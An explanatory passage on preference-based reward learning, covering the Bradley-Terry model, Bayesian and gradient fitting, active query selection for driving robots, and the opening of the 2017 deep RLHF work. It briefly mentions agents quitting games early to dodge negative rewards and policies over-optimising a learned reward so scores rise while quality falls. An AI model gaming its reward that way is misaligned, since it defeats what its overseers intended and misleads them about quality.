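# From Bayesian preference learning to gradient-trained reward models in robotics and language models

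## How comparisons become a reward: a posterior or a loss

Preference-based reward learning is a family of machine-learning methods that infer what people want from their choices between pairs of behaviours. A person watches two clips of a robot arm, or reads two answers to the same question, and picks the better one. An algorithm uses many such choices to fit a reward function, which scores any behaviour. A second algorithm then trains the robot or language model to produce behaviour that scores highly. The best-known of these methods is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to train ChatGPT.

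Researchers have fitted the reward in two ways. Early work in robotics often kept a probability distribution over possible reward functions and updated it after every answer. RLHF usually keeps a single reward function, a neural network, and adjusts it by gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure that trains most neural networks. In its full form, RLHF repeatedly trains the system, collects new comparisons of its current behavior, and refits the reward.

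Learning behaviour from comparisons is older than the name RLHF. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to two groups who proposed it independently in 2011. Both groups trained behaviour directly from the comparisons. Fitting a reward first and then training against it came later and is now the dominant approach.

### Policies, rollouts and rewards

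A policy assigns a probability to each possible action in the current state, and training changes those probabilities. Running the policy produces a rollout, which is a sequence of states and actions for a robot (roboticists call this a trajectory) or a piece of text for a language model. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer defines the reward for each step, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the expected total reward over a rollout.

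Writing that reward by hand is difficult. Kaufmann and colleagues mention agents that quit a game early to avoid negative rewards, and it is hard to say what formula would suit a robot that helps around the house. A person can instead show the machine what to do, but in the lecture *Learning from Human Feedback*, the roboticist Erdem Bıyık gives several reasons why demonstrations fall short: a robot with many joints is hard to steer by hand, people act suboptimally in risky situations, and they do not like their own demonstrations. Asking people to score the robot's behaviour has problems too. Bıyık illustrates this with patches of blue. Judging which of two patches is darker is much easier than judging how dark a single patch is.

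Comparisons are easy to make, but a yes-or-no answer contains at most one bit of information. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that reward functions learned from so little information can depend on features that happened to accompany the preferred behaviour.

The reward model is the function fitted to the answers. R(A) denotes the score it gives to behaviour A, and w denotes its adjustable numbers. In the robotics work, R is often a function of a few features that an engineer picks by hand. Bıyık's examples include the final distance to a notebook, the smallest distance to an obstacle and the average speed. If R is a weighted sum of such features, w is the list of weights. In RLHF, w is the full set of parameters of a neural network. When the reward applies to single steps, R(A) is the sum over the steps, so an answer about a whole clip also constrains the scores of the steps within it.

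### The Bradley-Terry model

To learn R from choices, one needs an assumption about how choices depend on R. Nearly all the work uses the model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, begins with its original form, in which every item has a positive strength and wins a comparison with probability equal to its share of the two strengths. An item of strength 3 beats an item of strength 1 three times in four. Setting each strength to the exponential of a reward, so that the reward can be any number at all, gives

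P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))) = σ(R(A) − R(B)),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5. A lead of 1 gives 0.73, a lead of 2 gives 0.88 and a lead of 4 gives 0.98. The person is therefore noisy in a particular way, with frequent mistakes on close calls and rare ones on clear cases.

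The formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding the same constant to every reward leaves the probabilities unchanged, and comparisons alone cannot determine the reward's zero point. Scaling the rewards does change the probabilities. Bıyık's model multiplies every reward by a factor β, which represents how consistently the person chooses. Doubling β has the same effect on the probabilities as doubling R, so a large reward gap cannot be distinguished from a very consistent person unless β or R is constrained separately.

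One justification for the logistic curve comes from economics. Suppose a person feels each option's reward plus some random disturbance, and picks whichever feels better. According to the *Conclusion* of Stanford's textbook on the subject, disturbances with a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer tail on one side) produce the logistic curve. Gaussian disturbances produce a similar model, the Thurstone model.

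The model also has consequences that real people violate. It implies that if A beats B at odds of 3 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, then A beats C at 9 to 1, and that nobody prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. These regularities follow from the psychologist Duncan Luce's axiom that the relative appeal of two options does not depend on what other options are available. Bıyık's counterexample is a coffee menu, where adding a larger cup draws customers towards the middle sizes. He still uses the model, as does most of the field. Bayesian and gradient-based methods both make this assumption, so neither is safer when it fails.

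### Updating a distribution over rewards

Suppose a person has answered n comparisons. Let Aᵢ be the behaviour that won comparison i and Bᵢ the one that lost. If the answers are independent once w is known, the probability of getting all of them is the product

P(answers | w) = Π σ(R(Aᵢ) − R(Bᵢ)).

Statisticians call this the likelihood of w. A Bayesian also needs a prior, P(w), which states how plausible each w was before anyone answered. Bayes' rule combines the two:

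P(w | answers) = P(answers | w) × P(w) / P(answers).

The result is the posterior, a probability distribution over reward functions given the comparisons. In principle, we can update it after each new answer by multiplying the probability of every w by the probability of that answer under w, then rescaling so the total is 1. This shifts probability toward the reward functions that made the answer more likely.

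The rescaling is difficult because P(answers) is an integral over every possible w, and for the Bradley-Terry likelihood it has no convenient formula. Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, the lecture slides for the same textbook, uses the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, which draws samples from the posterior without computing the integral. The algorithm starts at some value of w and repeatedly proposes a small random move. Each time, it scores the old and new points by multiplying prior by likelihood. If the new point scores higher, the algorithm moves there. If it scores lower, the algorithm moves with probability equal to the new score divided by the old, and otherwise stays where it is. P(answers) would appear in both scores, so it cancels. After enough steps, the fraction of samples in each region of w is about equal to that region's posterior probability. If 900 out of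 1,000 samples put a positive weight on distance from the obstacle, the probability that the person cares about keeping clear of it is about 0.9.

Sampling takes little computation with a handful of weights and a few dozen answers, but the amount grows with both. Every proposed move requires computing the likelihood of the whole data set, and Stanford puts production data sets at 10,000 to more than 100,000 comparisons. At that size, sampling takes a lot of computation. A neural network adds more because the walk must explore millions of dimensions or more.

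### Minimising a comparison loss

The other route looks for the one w that makes the observed answers most probable. Products of many probabilities are awkward to work with, so practitioners take the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum, and flip the sign, which turns maximising into minimising. This gives the comparison loss:

L(w) = −Σ log σ(R(Aᵢ) − R(Bᵢ)).

An answer adds nothing to the loss if the model gave it probability 1, and 0.69 if the model gave it probability 0.5. It adds much more if the model confidently predicted the opposite answer. Lambert points out that the literature also writes each term in the equivalent form log(1 + exp(R(Bᵢ) − R(Aᵢ))).

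Gradient descent needs the slope of the loss with respect to w. Let pᵢ = σ(R(Aᵢ) − R(Bᵢ)) be the probability that the current model gives to the answer the person actually gave. Then

∇L(w) = −Σ (1 − pᵢ) × (∇R(Aᵢ) − ∇R(Bᵢ)).

The second bracket is the direction in which w must move to raise the winner's score relative to the loser's. The first bracket scales that movement by the probability the model had assigned to the opposite answer. An answer the model predicted at 0.99 therefore gets a weight of only 0.01, while one it predicted at 0.05 gets 0.95. Each training step moves w a short distance against the gradient, so surprising answers influence it most, including those that are surprising only because the person clicked the wrong button.

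The Elo rating system in chess uses a version of this rule. After each game, the winner's rating rises and the loser's falls by the same amount, which is larger when the result is less expected. Stanford shows that this update is one gradient step on the Bradley-Terry likelihood for a single game. The step size is the K-factor, which scales the rating change.

Because the loss is a sum with one term for each comparison, a small random batch of comparisons is enough to estimate its gradient. The procedure needs no integral or random walk, and it works for any reward model whose gradient a computer can calculate, including a neural network of any size. It produces a point estimate, which is a single reward function with no record of how plausible the others were.

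The two routes are closer than they look. Taking the negative logarithm of Bayes' rule gives

−log P(w | answers) = L(w) − log P(w) + a constant.

The constant is log P(answers), which does not depend on w and so does not affect where the minimum lies. The weights that minimise the sum of the comparison loss and the negative log-prior therefore also maximise the posterior. For a normal prior centred on zero, the negative log-prior is, up to a constant, a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. Machine-learning practitioners routinely use this penalty, called L2 regularisation, often with no Bayesian intention. A penalty of λ/2 times the sum of squares corresponds to a prior variance of 1/λ, so a heavier penalty is equivalent to a firmer prior belief that the weights are small.

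Moving from the posterior to the penalised loss therefore keeps the same theory of human choice, the same data and the same best guess, but loses the spread around that guess. Removing the penalty also drops the prior, which has its own drawback.

### Two answers and one weight

For example, suppose the reward R has a single weight w, which multiplies one feature, such as the distance a robot keeps from an obstacle. A person compares two pairs of rollouts and both times picks the rollout whose feature is larger by 1. Each answer then has probability σ(w), and both answers together have probability σ(w)².

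Suppose w can only be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2, and all five values are equally plausible at the start. The table gives the posterior after the two answers, and after a third comparison of the same kind in which the person makes the opposite choice.

| w | Probability of one answer, σ(w) | Probability of both answers | Posterior after two answers | Posterior after a third, contrary answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
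| −2 | 0.12 | 0.014 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| −1 | 0.27 | 0.072 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.534 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.776 | 0.47 | 0.22 |

After two answers, w = 2 is the most probable value, but it has less than half of the probability, and there is still about a one in five chance that the person is indifferent to the distance or wants it smaller. Averaging over the whole posterior gives a 0.74 chance that the person will again choose the larger distance, while using only w = 2 gives 0.88.

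For the same two answers, with w free to be any number, the comparison loss is L(w) = 2 log(1 + exp(−w)). It is 1.39 at w = 0, 0.63 at w = 1 and 0.25 at w = 2, and it keeps falling as w grows, so no finite w minimizes it. Both answers agree with "larger is better", so the best fit is a person who never errs, which requires an infinite weight. The same thing happens with more weights whenever some reward function predicts every answer correctly, because doubling that function lowers the loss further.

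A standard normal prior (mean 0, variance 1) fixes this by adding w²/2 to the loss, which puts the minimum where w = 2(1 − σ(w)), near w = 0.675. The curvature of the penalised loss at that point gives a rough estimate of the spread that the point estimate omits. The standard deviation is about 0.83, compared with 1 for the prior, so the two comparisons have moved the best guess by a fair amount but narrowed the range only slightly.

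The first step of gradient descent from w = 0 is the same with and without the prior, because the prior has no slope at zero. The model gives each answer a probability of 0.5, so each comparison contributes −0.5 to the gradient, which totals −1. With a step size of 0.5, w moves to 0.5. The next two steps take w to 0.88 and 1.17 without the prior, and it continues to grow without bound. With the prior, they take it to 0.63 and 0.66, where it begins to settle.

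In practice, the plain fit is stopped early, which keeps the weights finite and so partly substitutes for an explicit prior. Lambert reports that reward models for language are usually trained for only one pass through the data, to avoid overfitting. Noise that makes people's answers disagree can also keep the scale of the reward finite. With the third, contrary answer included, the plain loss has a minimum at w ≈ 0.69, where σ(w) = 2/3.

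### The two changes

Bıyık comes to RLHF by way of two questions about the Bayesian method he has been teaching. One is how to solve the optimisation problem that the posterior poses. The other is where the trajectories that people compare come from in the first place. His next slide answers them with "two major changes to preference-based reward learning":

1. In place of Bayesian learning, write down a loss function and learn by gradient updates.
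2. After learning a reward, train a policy with it, and use that policy to generate the trajectories for the next round of reward learning.

The accompanying diagram shows a loop. The policy produces rollouts, people rank pairs of them, the loss is computed from the rankings, gradient updates change the reward function, and reinforcement learning on the new reward changes the policy.

On that slide Bıyık writes the loss as the negative posterior, −P(w | answers). This is lowest at the same w as the negative log-posterior, because the logarithm preserves order, but it would fail as a training loss on a computer. A model that has learned nothing yet gives each answer probability 0.5, so a thousand comparisons have a joint probability of about 10 to the power −301. That is far too small for the number formats in which neural networks usually train, and the slope would vanish too. Averaging the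 probabilities over the comparisons would not solve this, since Lambert notes that maximising an average probability is a different problem from maximising an average log-probability. In practice, people therefore minimise the negative log-likelihood, and if they include a prior, they add it as a penalty.

Even in the Bayesian part of the same lecture, Bıyık writes the goal as finding the w with the highest posterior probability, which is a point estimate. He uses the rest of the distribution to choose which comparison to ask about next. A robot that acts on its single best guess would therefore lose little by switching to a loss function, but one that relies on the posterior to pick its questions would lose a great deal.

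The two changes are mathematically independent. One could sample from a posterior while collecting fresh comparisons from a policy in training, or fit a network by gradient descent to comparisons collected only once. Fresh comparisons help because a reward model fitted only to an untrained policy's behaviour must extrapolate when it scores the very different behaviour of a skilled one. A policy trained hard against these extrapolated scores may find behaviour that the model overrates, so that the score rises while true quality falls, a problem researchers call over-optimisation.

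In the generic version of the loop that Kaufmann and colleagues describe, the policy trains on a reward that keeps changing, although most of the algorithms people use assume a fixed reward. They also point out that the loss measures how well the reward model predicts choices between pairs, whereas the policy is trained to maximise the model's output, and a reward model can predict choices well and still be a poor objective for the policy.

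### What a single best fit leaves out

The choice of method may matter little for accuracy. Stanford compared sampling, maximum likelihood and Elo updates on a simulated problem with 50 language-model responses and 200 comparisons, 10% of which had noisy labels. All three methods recovered scores that correlated with the true ones, but only sampling also gave intervals for how far off each score might be. The test was easy because the true score was a linear function of eight numbers describing each response. Learning a reward is harder when its correct form is unknown.

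The intervals matter because a reward model's predictions can be uncertain for two different reasons. One is label noise, the inconsistency of people's answers, which remains even when the reward function is known exactly. For example, if two behaviours are equally good, no one can reliably predict which one a person will pick. The other is epistemic uncertainty about the reward, which more comparisons could reduce.

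A single probability cannot separate the two. In the one-weight example, suppose the model predicts a new comparison at 0.5. We may know that w is 0, so the person does not care about the feature and a hundred more answers would add no information about w. Or the posterior may be split evenly between w = −2 and w = 2. The prediction is still 0.5, the average of 0.12 and 0.88, but one answer would move the odds to 88 to 12. A posterior distinguishes these two cases, whereas a point estimate of w = 0 fits both.

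The common substitute is an ensemble, a set of reward models that start from different random values or train on different samples of the data. The data presumably determine the answer where the models' predictions agree, and more comparisons would probably help where they differ. Kaufmann and colleagues treat ensembles and Bayesian posteriors as the two main ways of representing epistemic uncertainty. Ensembles are much easier to add to a gradient-based system because each member is another run of the same training.

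An ensemble is only a rough measure of uncertainty, though. In the one-weight example, five models trained with the penalised loss on the two answers all end at w = 0.675, even if they start at different values. Their disagreement is zero, although the posterior's standard deviation is about 0.83. Training them on resampled data would not help because the two comparisons are identical. Neural networks do end in different places after different starts, so their disagreement is informative in practice, but it depends on how training happened to go as well as on how much the comparisons leave uncertain.

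Four questions bring out what a given system gains and loses by these choices:

- What form does the reward take? It may be a weighted sum of a few features or a neural network with no features chosen in advance.
- How does an answer update it? The answer may reweight a whole distribution or contribute one term to a gradient.
- Where do the compared behaviours come from? Offline collection fixes the comparisons before training begins, and online collection gathers them during training, on the current policy's rollouts.
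- What limits the method? It may be the number of questions a person will put up with, the computing that a posterior requires, or how soon the reward model stops being trustworthy once the policy has moved away from the behaviour that people judged.

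## Learning driving preferences with a posterior

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, applied the Bayesian method to driving. A person watches two short drives by a simulated car and picks the better one. A program updates its posterior over reward functions and uses it to build the next pair of drives. Sadigh and colleagues have the program choose the drives because, they note, the learned reward depends heavily on which ones the person sees.

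### The car, its features and its reward

The simulator is two-dimensional and contains the car whose behaviour the person judges and at least one other vehicle. In the later version described in *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019), the car receives a steering value and an acceleration value five times, and holds each pair for 10 time steps. These ten numbers determine the whole 50-step drive, given the starting positions and the other car's movements.

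Four features summarise each drive. Each is the average over the drive of one quantity:

- lane keeping: exp(−30d²), where d is the distance to the nearest lane centre
- speed error: (v − 1)², where v is the car's speed
- heading: cos θ, where θ is the angle between the car's direction and the road's
- closeness to the other car: exp(−7x² − 3y²), where x and y are the horizontal and vertical distances between the two cars

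The lane-keeping quantity is 1 at the centre of the lane, 0.74 at a distance of 0.1 and 0.07 at a distance of 0.3. The researchers chose the constant 30, which sets how quickly it falls, and comparisons cannot change it. Bıyık's thesis, *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), uses five features, one of which penalises closeness to the edges of the road.

The reward is a weighted sum of the features, so learning it means learning four or five weights. Someone who wants the car to keep its distance from others has a negative weight on closeness. When a person compares drives A and B, only the difference between their feature lists matters. If ψ denotes that difference, the Bradley-Terry model becomes

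P(A preferred to B) = σ(w · ψ),

where w · ψ multiplies each weight by the matching feature difference and adds up the results. The weights for which w · ψ = 0 form a flat boundary through the origin of the space of possible weights. Each answer shifts probability towards one side of the boundary, and boundaries at different angles gradually narrow down the direction of w.

### Sampling the weights

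Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, restate the 2017 method before extending it. The prior allows only weight vectors w of length 1 or less, because w and 2w rank every pair of drives the same way. Under the Bradley-Terry model, however, a longer w means that the person chooses more consistently, so the prior also limits how consistent the modelled choices can be. If the feature vectors of two drives differ by a vector of length 1, no permitted w gives either answer a probability above σ(1) ≈ 0.73. The limit also stops the weights from growing forever when all the answers agree, as they would under an unpenalised comparison loss.

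An adaptive Metropolis algorithm draws samples from the posterior. It is a variant of Metropolis-Hastings that adjusts its proposed moves based on the samples it has already drawn. To speed up sampling, Bıyık and Sadigh replace the logistic function σ(z) with min(1, exp(z)). This gives 1 instead of 0.88 at z = 2, and 0.14 instead of 0.12 at z = −2. For both functions, the value at z = 2 is exp(2) times the value at z = −2, so the replacement preserves the odds between an answer and its opposite.

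Sadigh and colleagues use a log-concave distribution, meaning one whose logarithm never curves upwards. It cannot have two separate peaks, so a random walk through it is unlikely to settle around one good explanation of the answers and miss another. This property comes from the reward being linear in w. If the reward depended on w in a more complicated way, as in a neural network, the posterior could have many peaks.

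### Choosing the next pair by volume removal

Once an answer has reweighted the posterior, and until the program rescales it, the probabilities add up to less than 1, and the missing amount is the "volume" that the answer removed. The program does not know which answer it will get, so it scores a pair by the smaller of the two possible removals:

score = min(E[1 − P(A preferred | w)], E[1 − P(B preferred | w)]).

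E is the average over the posterior samples. The program looks for the pair with the highest score. For any w the two probabilities add up to 1, so the score is the smaller of p and 1 − p, where p is the average probability that the person prefers A. The highest possible score is 0.5, which occurs when the program's prediction, averaged over the samples, gives both options equal probability.

The program creates each pair of drives rather than choosing from a list of recorded ones. It varies the starting state, the other car's actions and the two sets of commands for the learning car with a quasi-Newton method, which uses the score's slope and an estimate of its curvature to increase the score. Because the program searches over commands and the simulator computes the resulting motion, every pair is physically possible.

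Planning the best possible sequence of questions is computationally intractable, so the program picks each question as if it were the last. Sadigh and colleagues proved a bound on how far this method can fall short of the best adaptive strategy. As Bıyık and Sadigh restate it, the program removes at least 1 − ε times as much volume as that strategy if it asks ln(1/ε) times as many questions. For example, asking about three times as many questions gets it within 5% of the best strategy (ε = 0.05). The proof relies on diminishing returns, meaning that a question removes less volume when it comes after others.

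The bound assumes that people answer according to the Bradley-Terry model. It also ignores errors from representing the posterior by samples and from a search that may stop at a locally optimal pair. Even if the assumption holds and these errors are negligible, the bound concerns volume and doesn't directly guarantee how close the learned weights are to the person's own.

### The first tests

In simulated driving, Sadigh and colleagues' method converged on the desired reward faster than either a method that did not choose its questions actively or one that did not synthesise new pairs.

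These studies score the learned weights by alignment, the cosine of the angle between the true weights and the posterior average. Alignment is 1 if the two point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. It ignores the length of w, so it cannot show whether the program has judged the person's consistency correctly.

Bıyık and Sadigh tested the method again on six simulated tasks. On an artificial task in which the commands are the features, it needed fewer questions than any alternative. It did poorly on a lunar lander and a ball-tossing robot, and they think this was because the search got stuck. Noisy answers cannot explain the failure, because the simulated person on those two tasks never made a mistake.

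Sadigh and colleagues also ran a study with real people, and the learned rewards were similar across participants. Bıyık and Sadigh found much the same with 10 people, and attribute the similarity to the task, which mainly captures natural driving behaviour. Two of the 10 differed somewhat. One preferred a collision to leaving the road, and the other regarded some collisions as near misses that were acceptable for the sake of speed. The posteriors for these two were wider than for the rest, which a point estimate would not have shown.

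### The fault in volume removal

Two years after the original paper, Bıyık, Sadigh and three co-authors proved that volume removal gives the maximum score to a question whose answer carries no information. If the program shows the same drive twice, the probability of choosing either copy is 0.5 whatever the person's weights are. The average is therefore also 0.5, which gives the pair the maximum score.

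Before rescaling, the answer to an identical pair halves the probability of every w. Ten such questions would remove 99.9% of the volume, but rescaling would return the posterior to what it was at the start. A method can therefore meet a guarantee about removed volume without learning anything. This failure depends on scoring pairs with the logistic probability. With min(1, exp(z)) instead, an identical pair has z = 0, so both answers get a factor of 1 and no volume is removed.

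Bıyık and colleagues attribute the method's success to its imperfect search. The score has many local peaks, and the optimiser tended to stop at one of them before it reached an identical pair. The convergence bound does not account for this kind of error.

Volume removal can also select pairs that are too similar for a person to compare reliably. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a robot learning how fast to reach for a plate, when all speeds from 0 to 10 metres per second are equally plausible. To split the range in half, the robot asks the person to choose between 4.9 and 5.1. A reliable answer would rule out half of the speeds, but people can't see the difference, so the answer is close to random.

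When the prediction is 0.5, the program may learn nothing from the answer or a great deal, as in the earlier one-weight example. The program could use the full posterior to tell these cases apart, but volume removal chooses a question using only the average prediction, which is 0.5 in both.

### Information gain

Bıyık and colleagues replaced the score with information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty about w, measured in bits:

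information gain = H(answer) − E[H(answer | w)].

H is entropy, which is 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certain outcome. The first term measures how uncertain the program's prediction of the answer is. The second measures how unsure the person would be, averaged over the plausible values of w. A good question therefore has an answer that the program cannot predict but the person can give with confidence.

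The five-point posterior in the opening section, which put about four fifths of the probability on w = 1 and w = 2, shows how the two scores differ. The table gives the scores for three possible next questions, in which the two rollouts differ in that feature by 0, 1 or 2.

| Difference in the feature | Average probability of choosing the larger | Volume-removal score | Program's uncertainty (bits) | Person's expected uncertainty (bits) | Information gain (bits) |
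|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (identical) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.825 | 0.714 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.658 | 0.408 | 0.25 |

Volume removal ranks the three questions in exactly the wrong order. The larger difference makes the answer easier to predict, which lowers the volume score, but it reduces the person's own uncertainty by more. Even the best of these questions yields only a quarter of a bit, well below the one-bit ceiling for a choice between two options. (Bıyık and colleagues write the volume score in a slightly different form, which for two options equals 2p(1 − p). It gives 0.38 for the middle row but ranks pairs in the same order.)

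Switching to information gain adds almost no computation, because the program computes both scores from the same posterior samples. Information gain also has diminishing returns, so a similar bound holds for the amount of information gained. The proof assumes a finite set of possible questions and again ignores sampling error.

The program can also use the new score to decide when to stop asking questions. Suppose each question must be expected to yield a minimum number of bits to justify the person's time. The program should stop once no available question meets its minimum. With a minimum of 0.2 bits, it would ask about the pair that differs by 2 but not the pair that differs by 1. This rule is optimal because information gain has diminishing returns, so a question that falls short now will not be expected to yield more later.

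### Measured gains in learning and ease

Bıyık and colleagues compared the two scores on the driving simulator, the ball-tossing robot, an artificial linear system and a simulated Fetch robot, which reached for an object among obstacles. They drew 100 random sets of true weights and simulated a person with noisy answers for each. Learning was faster with information gain on all four tasks. The simulated people also made fewer mistakes when information gain chose the questions, especially early on.

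Letting people answer "about equal" helped both volume removal and information gain. In the model, a person gives this answer with probability 0.46 when two options are equally good. This makes volume removal less likely to choose an identical pair, because the answers no longer split evenly between two choices. The third answer also reduces errors. Even with it, learning was still faster with information gain than with volume removal.

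The study with real people involved 15 participants for driving and tossing, and 12 for the physical Fetch robot. Each answered 30 questions, 15 from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced which. On a seven-point scale, they rated the information-gain questions as easier on all three tasks (p < 0.005). They also reported fewer indistinguishable pairs among these questions, and the difference was statistically significant for driving and tossing. For those two tasks, the researchers ended by showing each person one trajectory optimised for each learned reward. People preferred the one from information gain on both tasks (p < 0.05). The researchers left the Fetch robot out of this comparison because optimising its trajectories would have taken too long.

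This last result matters most because it tests the learned reward, not just how easy the questions are to answer. However, the sample is small, and the researchers first asked people to rank the features so that they would answer consistently. People without that preparation may fit the choice model less well. Information gain is more vulnerable to this problem than volume removal because it also uses the choice model to predict which questions will be easy. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that the model's accuracy limits the method.

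### Shorter waits through batches

The original method made people wait too long between questions. In Bıyık and Sadigh's tests, it took 79 seconds on average to produce each driving question, because it had to sample the posterior and search again after every answer. They proposed generating questions in batches of 10. The program updates the posterior only after all 10 answers, so it chooses the tenth question without using the first nine answers.

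The batch methods also give up the continuous search. The program draws 500,000 pairs of trajectories once, at random, and reuses them throughout. For each batch it scores all the pairs, keeps the 200 best and selects 10 of those. Simply taking the top 10 tends to produce near-duplicates, since similar pairs have similar scores. Bıyık and Sadigh therefore tried three ways of spreading the questions out:

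- Medoid selection groups the 200 pairs into 10 clusters by their feature differences and takes the most central pair from each.
- Boundary medoid selection does the same after discarding every pair that is not on the outer edge of the set.
- Successive elimination finds the two pairs that are closest to each other, drops the less informative one, and repeats this until 10 are left.

On the artificial task, where they compared the methods over repeated runs, all three beat the plain top 10, and successive elimination did best on average. Choosing questions one at a time still needed fewer answers than any batch method, while random questions needed more. The waiting times were very different:

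| Task | One question at a time (seconds per question) | Successive elimination (seconds per question) |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 79.2 | 5.5 |
| Lunar lander | 177.4 | 4.1 |
| Mountain car | 96.4 | 3.8 |
| Swimmer | 188.9 | 4.1 |
| Ball tossing | 149.3 | 3.9 |

Each of the 10 participants answered 150 questions. At these average times, computing 150 driving questions would have taken about 3.3 hours with the one-at-a-time method and about 14 minutes with the batch method. After 70 answers, the learned reward produced safe and sensible driving in a test where the speed was fixed and the program controlled only the steering. The ball-tossing task took about 100 answers.

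Bıyık and Sadigh concede that the comparison of times favours the batch methods, because these choose questions from a ready-made pool while the original method searches a continuous space. They argue that the original method would be slow even with a pool, since it must still sample the posterior after every answer. The theoretical bound suggests that batching increases the number of questions much more than it did in the experiments. For batches of 10, the bound multiplies the number of questions by 10, but only because the proof assumes that nine of every 10 questions provide no information.

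*Batch Active Learning Using Determinantal Point Processes* (2019) also addresses near-duplicate questions, using a probability distribution over whole sets of questions that favours varied sets. Its driving test used 200 simulated reward functions, half for tuning the method and half for testing it. The APReL software library now provides active preference-learning techniques for any simulation that follows the standard OpenAI Gym format.

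### One demonstration and some comparisons

Each answer to a comparison question carries little information, even when the question is well chosen. A demonstration carries far more because it shows a whole sequence of actions, but people often demonstrate badly. The Stanford AI Lab describes comparisons as more accurate and demonstrations as more informative.

Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, combine demonstrations and comparisons in a method called DemPref. The demonstrations provide a rough prior over the weights w, which the comparisons then refine. The method also uses the demonstrations to guide which trajectories it asks about. A posterior makes this combination easy because each kind of evidence multiplies the probability of each w, so the program needs only a model of how each kind depends on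 w.

In simulation, DemPref needed fewer comparisons than a method that used comparisons alone. A user study also compared it with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations only. DemPref reportedly used one demonstration and 15 comparisons, while inverse reinforcement learning used five demonstrations. People preferred DemPref, which suggests that a few comparisons can help a user more than several extra demonstrations when a robot is hard to steer. The study does not show how much of the benefit came from the comparisons, since the two systems also learned in different ways.

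*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) combines this work with information gain and again reports that information gain needs less data than volume removal.

### Where the method runs out

The most basic limit is the list of features. If a passenger cares about smooth braking and no feature measures it, the posterior will become narrow around weights that leave braking out. A narrow posterior can therefore still be wrong, because it measures uncertainty about the weights but not about the choice of features. Drivers in the user studies may have looked similar partly because four coarse features leave little room for people to differ.

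Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, tested a remedy on the driving task. To the hand-written features they added one computed by a small neural network, which they trained on the same comparisons. The extended reward predicted people's choices better than those features alone, and it differed from person to person. Another way to avoid the linear form is to use Gaussian processes, which keep a posterior over non-linear rewards.

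The number of weights is also small. The simulated robots and games in Bıyık and Sadigh's study have between three and six features. A set of 1,000 samples represents a posterior over six weights reasonably well, but it would cover very little of a space with thousands of dimensions. Each additional weight also requires more evidence, and because each answer provides only a fraction of a bit, a person may tire of answering before the computer reaches its limit.

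The search in query synthesis becomes harder as the behaviour gets longer. The driving program has to find ten numbers for each drive. The simulated Fetch robot receives commands for its gripper's position 19 times in each trajectory, and Bıyık and colleagues avoided continuous optimisation on it. Choosing queries from a fixed pool avoids this search, but the queries can then include only behaviours already in the pool.

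The pools consist of trajectories generated from random commands. Bıyık's thesis still used a database of 10,000 randomly generated driving questions to study preferences that change over time. A person's answers influence which pairs they see next, but do not improve the trajectories in the pool. In the original method, the optimiser creates new drives, but it searches for pairs whose answers would be informative, and these may not include any good driving. Neither version trains a policy and draws new comparisons from its behaviour as it improves.

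Learning from clumsy drives is less of a problem when the reward is linear and its features are adequate. The weight on closeness to another car is the same in a clumsy drive as in a skilled one, so a program can learn it from clumsy drives and a planner can use it to find skilled ones. A neural network that scores raw states and actions is not guaranteed to generalize from clumsy drives to skilled ones.

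## Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences, 2017

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used a neural network as the reward model, with no hand-picked features, and kept collecting comparisons while the policy trained. The group, mostly from OpenAI and DeepMind, wanted people with no knowledge of the algorithm to be able to teach the system. The main obstacle was the human time required, because a deep reinforcement learning system can need thousands of hours of experience, too much for anyone to watch in full.

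### Acting, asking and fitting

The system has two parts, a policy network and a reward model. Three processes run at the same time:

1. The policy acts in its environment, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to increase the sum of the predicted rewards.
2. A program cuts short clips from the resulting rollouts and shows them to a person in pairs.
3. Gradient descent adjusts the reward model to fit the person's answers.

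The processes are asynchronous, so the policy keeps training while the person decides. The person rarely has to wait, because the clips come from existing rollouts. Contractors answered a question every 3 to 5 seconds on average.

Each clip lasts between 1 and 2 seconds, which is 25 steps in the Atari games. The person can choose the left clip, choose the right clip, call a tie or click "can't tell". The two clips usually start from different situations, so one may look worse only because the policy was already in a bad position when the clip began. The instructions therefore told people to judge only what happens within the clip.

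The reward model scores single steps, so a clip's reward is the sum over its steps. With ties allowed, the comparison loss becomes

L = −Σ [μ log P(A preferred to B) + (1 − μ) log P(B preferred to A)].

Here μ is 1 if the person chose A, 0 if they chose B and 0.5 for a tie. The program discards pairs that people could not judge. The loss for a tie is lowest when the two clips have equal rewards, so training on ties moves the clips' rewards closer together.

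### Fitting thousands of weights to a few hundred answers

For the robot tasks, the reward model had two hidden layers of 64 units each. There were 4,096 weights between those two layers alone, compared with four or five in the whole driving reward. Christiano and colleagues fitted this network to about 700 comparisons. A network of that size can memorise 700 answers, including the mistaken ones, so they took several precautions to prevent this.

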